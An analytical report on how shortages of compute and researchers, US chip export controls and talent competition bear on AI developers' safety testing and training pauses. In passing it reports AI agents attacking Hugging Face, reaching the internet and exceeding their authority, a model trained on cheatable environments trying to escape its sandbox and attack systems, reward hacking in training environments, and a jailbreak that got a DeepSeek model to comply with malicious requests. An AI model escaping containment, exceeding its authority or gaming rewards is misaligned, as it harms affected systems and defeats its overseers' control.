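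According to Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, the deadlines are short, access is limited and tests are expensive all because developers aren't required to let testers in. A tester who complains may not get access to the next model. If Chan is right, cheaper GPUs would reduce testers' bills but wouldn't give them more time.

Longer testing before launch would also miss some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no customer had access to the newer of the two models involved. Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research argues that a badly behaved model could do harm during training or internal tests, well before launch. He and others want outside testing to start during training. Testers would then compete with training runs for chips, so a shortage would affect them more than it does now.

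### Shortage or rivalry?

The table sets the cases against the supply of compute at the time.

| Date | What happened | Reason given | Who gives it | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | One week of risk tests for GPT-4o | Fixed launch date | OpenAI staff, via the press | Easing |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 reached the highest-paying subscribers first | No spare GPUs | OpenAI | Easy in general, tight at OpenAI |
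| March 2025 | Safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro came weeks late | Release was experimental | Google | Easy in general |
| April 2025 | Testers got days with o3 | Competition, or faster tests | Financial Times; OpenAI | Easy in general, tight at OpenAI |
| May 2025 | Anthropic released Opus 4 without the promised definition | Newer policy had replaced the promise | Anthropic | Easy in general |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Avoiding a slowdown when rivals are close | Semafor | Tight |
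| April 2026 | Anthropic restricted Mythos | Hacking ability, or lack of chips | Anthropic; outside analysts | Tight, above all at Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Anthropic released Fable 5, then charged subscribers extra | Safeguards were ready, capacity was not | Anthropic | Tight |
| July 2026 | Some outside testers got days instead of weeks | Fast development, compute costs, voluntary access | Axios; Chan | Tight |
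| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training | Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Tight |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused frontier training for 11 days | Agent reached the internet | OpenAI | Tight |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its authority | OpenAI | Tight |
| Disclosed October 2026 | Anthropic delayed a training run by over a month | Risk of theft | Anthropic | Tight |

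Judging by the dates, shortage probably didn't cause the rushed tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4, one week with GPT-4o and sometimes less than a week with o3. Most of that decline came as the first GPU shortage was easing. The 2026 shortage began well after that, so it can't have caused the short deadlines, though it may have kept them short. It is still unknown whether deadlines will lengthen when chips become plentiful again, because rents for small clusters started to fall only in November and no account of testers' deadlines has appeared since.

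Comparisons between developers with and without chip shortages also give little support to the theory. In early 2025, OpenAI said it was out of GPUs, while Google had its own chips and data centres, yet both drew complaints about a hurried release within a few weeks of each other. In 2026, Anthropic was probably shorter of compute than OpenAI, which told investors that its early spending on capacity gave it an advantage. But Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public for about four months. These comparisons are weak because the companies are very different, and Anthropic's lead made waiting easier.

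The cases seem to fall roughly into two groups. People who complained of too little testing or weaker promises usually blamed a launch date or a rival when they gave a cause, as with GPT-4o, o3 and the dropped pledge. Chip supply clearly mattered in other cases, such as GPT-4.5 and subscribers' access to Fable 5, where fewer people got the model at first. The pauses at OpenAI and the delayed training run at Anthropic fit neither group, because both companies were responding to a specific security problem.

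The public record may exaggerate this division, because a chief executive can announce a GPU shortage as a sign of a product's popularity but would not announce cutting a safety test because of it. The outside testers interviewed by Axios are the only people in the table who connect scarce compute with worse testing, and they also blame the pace of development. So shortage may have harmed testing inside companies in ways nobody has reported. But the cases make it hard to argue that shortage was the main cause of rushed releases, which were already common without it.

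### What a training pause costs

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $49 million a day in the first half of 2026. That figure doesn't measure the cost of a pause, because much of the money pays for serving customers, who can keep using existing models. Under its take-or-pay contracts, the company also owes most of its bills whether or not it trains anything.

The cost of delaying the next model is the loss from getting it later, minus what the freed chips earn in the meantime. In a shortage, those chips can earn a lot. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company's cloud business would have grown by more than 40 percent if it had received all the newest GPUs, some of which went to Microsoft's own products and researchers. At Anthropic, about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, according to The Indian Express (2026), so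 extra capacity could turn into sales within days.

Suppose Alder stops a training run for 30 days. The run uses $10 million of compute a day, about a fifth of Anthropic's daily bill, and each day's delay to the new model costs Alder $30 million in profit. Waiting customers would pay $2 for each dollar of compute. The figures are invented and leave out the compute bill because Alder owes it in every case.

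| Situation | Loss from a later launch | Earned by freed chips | Extra rent to catch up | Cost of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs are plentiful, and Alder accepts the delay | $900 million | $0 | $0 | $900 million |
| GPUs are plentiful, and Alder rents more to catch up | $0 | $0 | $300 million | $300 million |
| GPUs are scarce and customers are waiting | $900 million | $600 million | None to rent | $300 million |
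| The same, but only half of the chips suit customers | $900 million | $300 million | None to rent | $600 million |
| GPUs are scarce and a rival overtakes Alder | $1,800 million | $600 million | None to rent | $1,200 million |

If Alder accepts the delay during a shortage, sales to waiting customers cut the cost of the pause by two thirds. But when GPUs are plentiful, Alder can make up the lost time by renting enough chips to double its supply for the following month. That would cost $300 million, assuming, optimistically, that twice the chips train the model twice as fast. In a shortage, Alder can't rent the extra chips, so it can't make up the month. A shortage therefore makes a pause cheaper only if the sales to waiting customers are worth more than the chance to catch up.

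Pausing a training run to serve waiting customers will rarely pay for itself, because a sensible company would already have moved the chips if customers were willing to pay more for them than the run was worth. Anthropic kept most of its compute for research and internal use while customers waited. Mowshowitz finds the likely reason in its filing, where the company describes using AI to improve AI as central to its plans and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic could still afford a pause, since it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

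How much a developer can earn during a pause also depends on why it paused. If its newest model may be unsafe to run, it has to sell access to an older one instead. OpenAI used part of its September pause to have AI agents attack its own systems, which takes up chips but brings in no direct revenue. A developer that stops training to protect its files from theft can sell the freed capacity as usual, provided its existing models are secure.

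In an industry-wide pause, no rival would overtake Alder, which removes the largest cost in the table. But every developer would offer its freed chips to customers at the same time. If Anthropic moved all its training, research and internal compute to serving customers, including free users, it would have about three times as much compute for them as in the first half of 2026. If its competitors did something similar, the queues would soon disappear and prices would fall, so the freed chips would then earn much less.

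## Chinese developers under chip export controls

American developers are hard to compare with one another because the same boom made chips scarce for all of them. US export controls come closer to an experiment. On known dates, the US government cut off part of the chip supply to developers in China but not to their American rivals. If shortage makes developers careless, safety practice in China should have got worse after those dates, or at least improved more slowly than in the United States.

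### What each rule removed

The October 2022 rule blocked chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, that combined high processing power with fast data exchange between chips, both of which large training runs need. Nvidia then designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data more slowly. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* explains that the United States tightened the limits in October 2023 to stop companies from designing chips that fell just below them. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the H100's processing power but plenty of fast memory, so it was poor at training but good at inference.

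In April 2025, the US government began to require a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

In January 2026, the United States began to consider case by case exports of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The conditions included a 25 percent tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). Beijing then restricted imports. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips but did not explain why.

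| Date | What the US changed | What Chinese developers could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Blocked the A100 and H100, and advanced chipmaking equipment | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Blocked the A800 and H800 | H20, and rented GPUs abroad |
| December 2024 | Blocked high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | H20, and rented GPUs abroad |
| April 2025 | Blocked the H20 | Stockpiles, Chinese chips and rented GPUs abroad |
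| July–August 2025 | Allowed the H20 again | H20, if Beijing didn't object |
| January 2026 | Allowed some H200 sales | H200, if Beijing let it in |
| November 2026 | Restricted large-scale renting abroad | Chinese chips, small overseas rentals and whatever H200s get through |

### Orders, deliveries and use

Chinese companies rushed to buy chips before several of these dates. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared new controls. About $1 billion was for delivery that year and the rest for 2024. The new rules came in October, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might have to cancel more than $5 billion of Chinese orders for 2024.

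Orders for Nvidia's H20 would also have greatly overstated China's stockpile of the chip. According to The Information, Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of them in the quarter that ended in late April, and said the new licence requirement had stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

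Companies also stockpiled memory and chipmaking equipment. Reuters reported in August 2024, four months before the memory controls, that Chinese firms were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory and that China provided about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from that product. Spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose from $36.6 billion in 2023 to $49.6 billion in 2024, according to the trade association SEMI. Fear of controls explains only part of that increase, because Beijing was also subsidising new factories for ordinary chips.

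By 2026, approval, sale, delivery and use had drifted far apart:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Approved by the US, December 2025 to May 2026 | Nearly 900,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD |
| Sold by Nvidia, late July to late October 2026 | $2.4 billion, or 80,000 chips if each cost $30,000 |
| Stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s |
| Obtained by Chinese users | About 10,000 H200s each for several large internet companies |
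| In use | Unknown |

The number approved comes from licensing data that a congressional committee released. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the sales figure comes from Nvidia and the rest from Reuters' sources. The chips in Hong Kong had about twice the processing power of Colossus 1, the data centre Anthropic rents from SpaceX, and were waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Part of China's shortage was therefore Beijing's choice, made to reduce dependence on American technology.

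### Ways round the controls

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them abroad. The October 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that sold computing time to one. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas rentals could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

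The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets these rentals. It requires a licence when a data centre outside the United States gives a Chinese-owned company more compute than about 750 H100s. Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, has looked for compute in Europe, but The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the limit applies worldwide. A company could presumably stay below the limit by renting at several separate sites. That would work for serving customers but not well for training one large model, because the limit also covers linked data centres that share a workload.

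Some chips reached China illegally. In WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks says that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in December that some American AI chips had been diverted to China. Huang did not specifically say they were Nvidia's. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. These patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

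All this makes it hard to say how short of compute any Chinese developer was. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counts known AI supercomputers and estimates that its database covers only 10 to 20 percent of China's total computing performance. The paper suggests the controls may have made owners more secretive, especially if they used smuggled chips.

### Did Chinese developers slow down?

DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had planned to launch a successor that May. The Financial Times reported in August that DeepSeek had tried to train it on Huawei chips, at the urging of Chinese officials, and had gone back to Nvidia's after repeated technical failures. The failed attempt and slow data labelling delayed the launch, and a shortage of Nvidia chips may also have contributed.

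The November 2026 chip rule threatened longer delays. Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 that month but missed the date, only days after the rule took effect. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Reuters' sources, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, also attributed delays to OpenAI and Anthropic becoming better at blocking distillation, which made it harder for Chinese developers to train on answers from American models. This was part of the reason Z.ai's model was late.

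Moonshot's estimate implies a very large loss of compute. If progress varies with the square root of research compute, as Gan assumes, losing a third of that compute slows progress by only 18 percent. A developer would have to lose three quarters of it for progress to halve. A loss that large is possible for Moonshot, which prefers overseas providers, but the estimate would be too pessimistic for China as a whole. Moonshot may also be exaggerating, since Chinese companies would like Washington to relax the rule.

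Larger companies expect delays too. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training of Tencent's next models. The company had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes. But Chinese factories can't keep up with demand, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, so the three companies may soon compete for the same scarce domestic chips.

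Developers also learned to train models with less computing power. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, says the company trained it on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) but uses only 37 billion for each token, which avoids most of the computation. DeepSeek also used less precise arithmetic where it could, and set aside part of each chip to manage the H800's slow connections. The final run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier experiments and staff.

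*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents this work as an adjustment to the controls. The work on slow connections clearly was an adjustment, since DeepSeek would have had little reason to do it on H100s. But every developer benefits from cheaper training, and Bryan Catanzaro's group at Nvidia made its models more efficient without facing export controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the idea of an AI race, cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. It concludes that controls may have made these companies stronger. However, they may have spent more on research just to replace what they could no longer buy.

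DeepSeek also lacked the server capacity to meet demand from users, so in February 2025 it stopped selling API credit for almost three weeks. A year later Anthropic, which was not subject to export controls, limited its customers' usage at busy times, so sudden success can cause this problem by itself.

Despite the export controls, Chinese models stayed fairly close to American ones. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Nobody knows what the gap would have been without the controls. Its size may also depend partly on how quickly Chinese developers can learn from American models, which would make it a poor guide to their supply of chips.

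### Safety practice before and after

The first controls came too early for a useful comparison of Chinese developers' safety practices before and after them. The United States imposed the controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Hardly any Chinese company had a chatbot to test then, and Anthropic did not publish its policy on dangerous models, the first of its kind, until September 2023. Safety practice in China has since grown from almost nothing, but it has also done so nearly everywhere else, where the controls did not apply.

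Later changes provide a little more evidence. In January 2025, the United States put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on a trade blacklist. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reported in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that by December Z.ai was sharing more about its safety work than it had a few months earlier. It reported the same improvement at xAI, which faced no export controls on its chips. Z.ai was also preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, which gave it another reason to disclose more.

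That index graded DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meta and xAI all in the D range, even though Meta and xAI were among the world's richest buyers of chips. If scarcity were the main reason for poor safety practice, Meta and xAI should have done much better than the two Chinese companies.

DeepSeek's safety reporting also improved. Its first paper on R1, in January 2025, contained little about safety. The version that *Nature* published that September had a much fuller safety evaluation, which the company expanded after comments from reviewers. The United States banned and then re-allowed exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that same year. Writing up an evaluation takes little compute, however, so the change is better evidence of the reviewers' influence than of any effect of chip supply.

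In September 2025, CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI may not be impartial, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, but a think tank affiliated with the Chinese state has found similar weaknesses. Most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests takes very little compute compared with training it, so a compute shortage is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

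The most direct claim that export controls harm safety comes from Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of conversations around China's main AI conference. Several people told its staff that American restrictions can leave developers with fewer resources for testing. They may be right, but many people in Chinese AI want the restrictions lifted, which could influence what they say. Asia Society also found that the leading Chinese developers mostly treat safety as complying with rules, so they might not use extra chips for it.

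The November 2026 rule still lets developers rent enough chips for testing, so a developer that gave up testing would be choosing to use those chips for something else. A developer can rent 750 H100s at one overseas site without triggering the new limit. Two weeks of use would provide 252,000 GPU-hours, or 9 percent of what DeepSeek used for V3's final training run, and would cost about $750,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

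Release dates don't show a rush either. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, about six months apart each time. When GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing, smaller model. A shortage favours releasing efficient models like this one quickly, but it is unknown whether Z.ai tested GLM-5.4 less than usual.

### Rules, open weights and company size

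China's own AI rules changed at the same time as its chip supply. Since August 2023, companies offering AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms. Officials care mainly about whether a model produces politically unacceptable content, so a Chinese developer may test a model extensively and still learn little about whether it could help someone build a weapon.

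Official attention to AI risks in China has been widening. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a state think tank added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. China's revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* says it adds no new legal requirement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* links fuller safety frameworks at five American developers to approaching deadlines in American and European law. If the gap between American and Chinese frameworks grew in 2026, those laws could explain it even if access to chips played no part.

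Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that Chinese rules can't recall copies held abroad, and that chip controls can't stop a company from publishing a model it has already trained. A developer that publishes weights can't monitor how every copy is used or widen access in stages, however many chips it has. It therefore seems fairer to compare these developers with others that publish weights.

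Comparing only open models could miss part of the effect, however. A company without enough GPUs to serve its users may publish its model's weights so that other companies can run the model for them. The shortage would then have weakened safety practice by encouraging open release. Open release need not mean less testing, though. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model, gpt-oss, for more safety tests, but it had far more staff and money than Moonshot. The French company Mistral is closer to Moonshot in size and also publishes weights, and the export controls do not restrict its access to chips.

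### Does holding China back relieve the pressure?

Supporters of controls hope that slowing Chinese developers will give American developers time to be careful. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January 2026 against selling chips to China, saying that sales would help the country's chip industry. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that a ban would help that industry more, by forcing it to make replacements for Nvidia's chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out both positions. Each man's company would profit from the policy he recommends, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

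A longer American lead helps safety only if American developers use it to slow down, but their closest rivals are each other. Suppose OpenAI is a month behind Anthropic and the best Chinese developer is seven months behind. If export controls push the Chinese developer back to ten months, Anthropic still has only a month before OpenAI catches up. The controls would matter more if the American developers agreed to slow down together, because Chinese developers would then be their main remaining competitors.

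The controls may also have made governments more competitive. Beijing kept 600,000 powerful chips out of the country while Chinese companies were short of compute, which makes sense if it expects a long contest and wants domestic suppliers to be ready. A government that urgently wanted the best model next year would have let the chips in. The controls may therefore be prolonging the race between states while slowing the race between companies. In the race model in which developers buy compute, an uneven shortage can similarly ease the pressure on the leader or push the developer that is behind to cut corners.

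The November 2026 rule may provide a better test, because it affects some Chinese developers much more than others. Moonshot relies on overseas compute, whereas iFlytek, a larger company, trains its models on Huawei chips. Both face the same Chinese rules. If Moonshot's testing of its next flagship, Kimi K4, shrinks and iFlytek's testing doesn't, a compute shortage becomes a more convincing explanation. Data centres already renting to Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get licences, and Kimi K4 may not appear until the middle of that year. The comparison also depends on both companies disclosing how long they tested, which no rule requires.

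## Competition for scarce researchers and its effect on safety teams

When chip prices rise, suppliers eventually build more factories. The supply of AI researchers responds more slowly, because training one takes years. A developer that offers higher pay mostly attracts people from other developers, universities and the organisations that test AI models. This could leave too few people to check what developers build.

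### Why money buys few extra experts

Spending on researchers equals their number times their average pay. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, uses this equation to show that if the number of researchers can't grow, a bigger budget only raises their pay. If AI developers together spend 50 percent more on researchers' salaries and average pay rises by 30 percent, they employ only about 15 percent more researchers.

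Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in the United States by comparing survey data on scientists' pay with changes in federal research spending. Between 1980 and 1984, a military build-up raised federal research spending by 11 percent relative to the size of the economy. According to Romer, Goolsbee estimated that this increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent.

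The data covered 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Electrical and mechanical engineers also gained, but civil and mining engineers, who did little defence work, did not. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore a less likely explanation for the result.

Forbes ASAP says most of the money went into higher salaries, but Goolsbee claims only "a significant fraction" in his summary. He concludes that usual estimates of how much research such spending produces may be 30 to 50 percent too high, which would put the true effect between two thirds and about three quarters of those estimates.

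A later study of Dutch tax breaks for research also found an effect on pay. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, estimate that a 10 percent increase in the share of wages the scheme covered raised researchers' pay by about 2 percent at first and 2.4 percent in the long run.

Higher pay also affects employers that get none of the new funding. Goolsbee found that military demand for engineers made research more expensive for private companies without federal contracts. A safety team could have the same problem when capability teams bid up salaries. If pay rises by 25 percent, a safety team with a fixed budget can employ 20 percent fewer people.

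Higher pay may lead more students to train as researchers, but they graduate years later. Freeman and Salzman describe a model in which this delay makes pay and student numbers rise and fall, so a shortage can later become a surplus. Immigration can respond faster. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates earned each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 among American citizens and doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 among non-citizens. Neither new graduates nor immigration quickly provides people who have already run a large AI training effort.

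### Who offered what in 2025

In 2025 Meta tried to build a new AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, largely by hiring from its rivals. Much of what the public heard about its job offers came from those rivals.

| Pay | Who says so | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | Sam Altman of OpenAI | A rival's claim, which Meta's technology chief denies |
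| $100 million in total pay for some recruits | Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief | A Meta executive, speaking to staff |
| $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, formerly of Apple | Bloomberg | A press report |
| Up to $300 million over four years | Trade press | A press report |
| $26.8 billion in future share-based pay for all Anthropic staff | Anthropic | A company filing |

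Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest" (Shibu, 2025). *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that he said the $100 million was some recruits' total pay, so he disputed the kind of payment more than its size. Three researchers who left OpenAI for Meta each denied getting a $100 million bonus (Republic World, 2025).

Both men had reasons to distort the figure. Siegler, a technology writer, suggests that a rival might publicise a huge figure to annoy Meta's existing employees, who earned far less. Bosworth was talking to those employees, so he had reason to play it down.

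Even the more modest accounts put the largest packages at $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. Meta's best-paid research engineers earned up to $440,000 in salary, and bonuses and shares could triple that to about $1.3 million, according to Fortune (2025). The largest packages were therefore worth more than 50 times as much per year.

Bosworth said OpenAI made counteroffers. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that rivals hired from Meta and from one another, and that Meta paid recruits for shares they lost by leaving their old jobs.

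Anthropic's accounts are better evidence than reports of individual offers. Its share-based pay rose from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The 2026 figure is about a quarter of what the company spent on compute, and it excludes a large class of share awards that Anthropic would start counting only once it sold shares to the public. The increase also reflects a larger staff and more valuable shares, so it doesn't measure how much harder Anthropic had to bid for each person.

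### Buying teams and keeping them

A company can also hire a team through a deal with the team's employer. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its new laboratory. The next month, just after OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf, a maker of AI programming tools, had collapsed, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. These payments also covered a shareholding or a licence, so the amount paid for the staff alone is unclear.

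The law affects how quickly researchers can change employers. California enforces almost no non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a rival after they leave, while Britain allows reasonable ones. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was using them to keep some staff away from competitors for up to a year. Such clauses delay safety researchers who want to join another developer for just as long as they delay capability researchers.

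Developers in California have to rely more on money to keep staff. Most of Anthropic's main share awards take four years to earn in full, so an employee who leaves early gives up part of the award. The company's revenue over 12 months was $6.6 million per employee, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That figure implies a staff of a little over 5,000, so the company's $26.8 billion of future share-based pay would average about $5 million each. A rival can repay a researcher for lost shares, but a charity or university usually can't.

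### Safety staff who leave

Higher pay doesn't seem to explain the best-known departures of 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic in February and warned of the risks. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. People who leave quietly for a better salary attract much less attention, so the public record probably understates the role of pay.

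OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had argued for keeping models' reasoning visible to people. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A staff shortage can't explain the firings, since a shortage should have made OpenAI more reluctant to lose researchers.

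When safety researchers leave or a team breaks up, the company may lose knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which tests give misleading results. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to help METR investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and his replacement would have to learn that history from colleagues and records. The danger was probably greater when OpenAI broke up its superintelligence alignment team in 2024, after the dispute over the team's promised compute, though the members who moved to other groups kept what they knew. The harm in either case is hard to measure, but a company could have new staff repeat a former team's tests and count the known faults they miss.

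### Too few people to check the work

The clearest case of too few reviewers comes from Anthropic. Reinforcement learning uses practice tasks, called environments, and some have faults that let a model earn a high score by cheating. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Software flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide what to do about each flag, and faults began to appear faster than staff could fix them.

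An increase in work can leave a team with a growing backlog. Suppose a team can review 100 flags a week. It keeps up with 80, but at 160 the backlog grows by 60 every week. The developer must then find more reviewers, slow down, or review each flag less carefully.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and put each of those back only after fixing it. Checks still sometimes failed because reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms.

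To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its closed environment and attack other systems. The publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved much less badly. The company suspects that faults it missed contributed to the incidents in which its models reached real computer systems, but it hasn't established this.

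Anthropic's experience comes closest to showing how a staff shortage could make a model more dangerous. But Anthropic was short of reviewers because it was producing more work to check, and there is no sign that rivals had hired them away, so matching rivals' job offers would not have helped much.

### Outside testers and the same few people

Outside institutes that test developers' models also compete with those developers for staff. Korbak and Balesni worked at two such institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, when they led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI later hired both Korbak and Balesni. The researcher Joe Carlsmith made a similar move, which he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, but his former employer funds AI safety work rather than testing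 models.

None of these cases shows that a developer outbid an institute. A researcher might accept lower pay to work on the newest models before anyone outside the company can use them. But charities and government institutes cannot offer shares, so the pay gap widens when developers' shares rise in value.

Plans for outside testers to work inside OpenAI and Anthropic increase demand for the same scarce researchers. METR, which is to have "employee-like access" at Anthropic, recently hired Ryan Greenblatt away from Redwood Research, where he was chief scientist. If governments require more outside testing without paying to train more testers, they may mostly raise testers' salaries, much as Goolsbee found for physicists.

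### Scarce staff can also demand caution

Researchers who are hard to replace can put pressure on their employers. Suppose an AI company wants to shorten its safety tests, which would earn it $50 million, and ten researchers threaten to resign if it does. If replacing each of them would cost $10 million, the company would lose $50 million overall by going ahead. The threat is less convincing if each researcher would lose $5 million in shares by resigning, unless a rival offers to make up the loss. Researchers who want faster progress can make the same threat, so scarcity makes a company more cautious only if enough of its hard-to-replace researchers want caution.

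On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By the next day, it had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

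The statement asks for the ability to slow down but doesn't ask any developer to do so now. It also had support from management. SmarterX counts more than 1,300 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman also said after the attack that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The attack may therefore have changed the minds of both researchers and executives without one group having to persuade the other.

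There is better evidence that researchers influenced OpenAI's politics. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Staff say they helped shift the company towards supporting regulation, while OpenAI says the growing abilities of its models drive its policy. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies must put safety first to keep their best researchers.

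Wiblin similarly argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that developers fear losing staff who decide their employer is behaving badly. He has reason to emphasise the power of staff because he is urging them to speak out, and the three firings at OpenAI showed that this power has limits.

### Taking safety methods to a new employer

A researcher who changes jobs takes knowledge to the new employer. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, OpenAI lost the co-leader of its alignment team, but Anthropic gained his experience. If Anthropic gave him more compute, the move could have helped safety overall. The same applies to Korbak and Balesni's move to OpenAI, which later used its agents' written reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

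Researchers can share safety methods without changing jobs. In the summer of 2026, Greenblatt drafted a proposal for developers to avoid designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and helped write a similar one.

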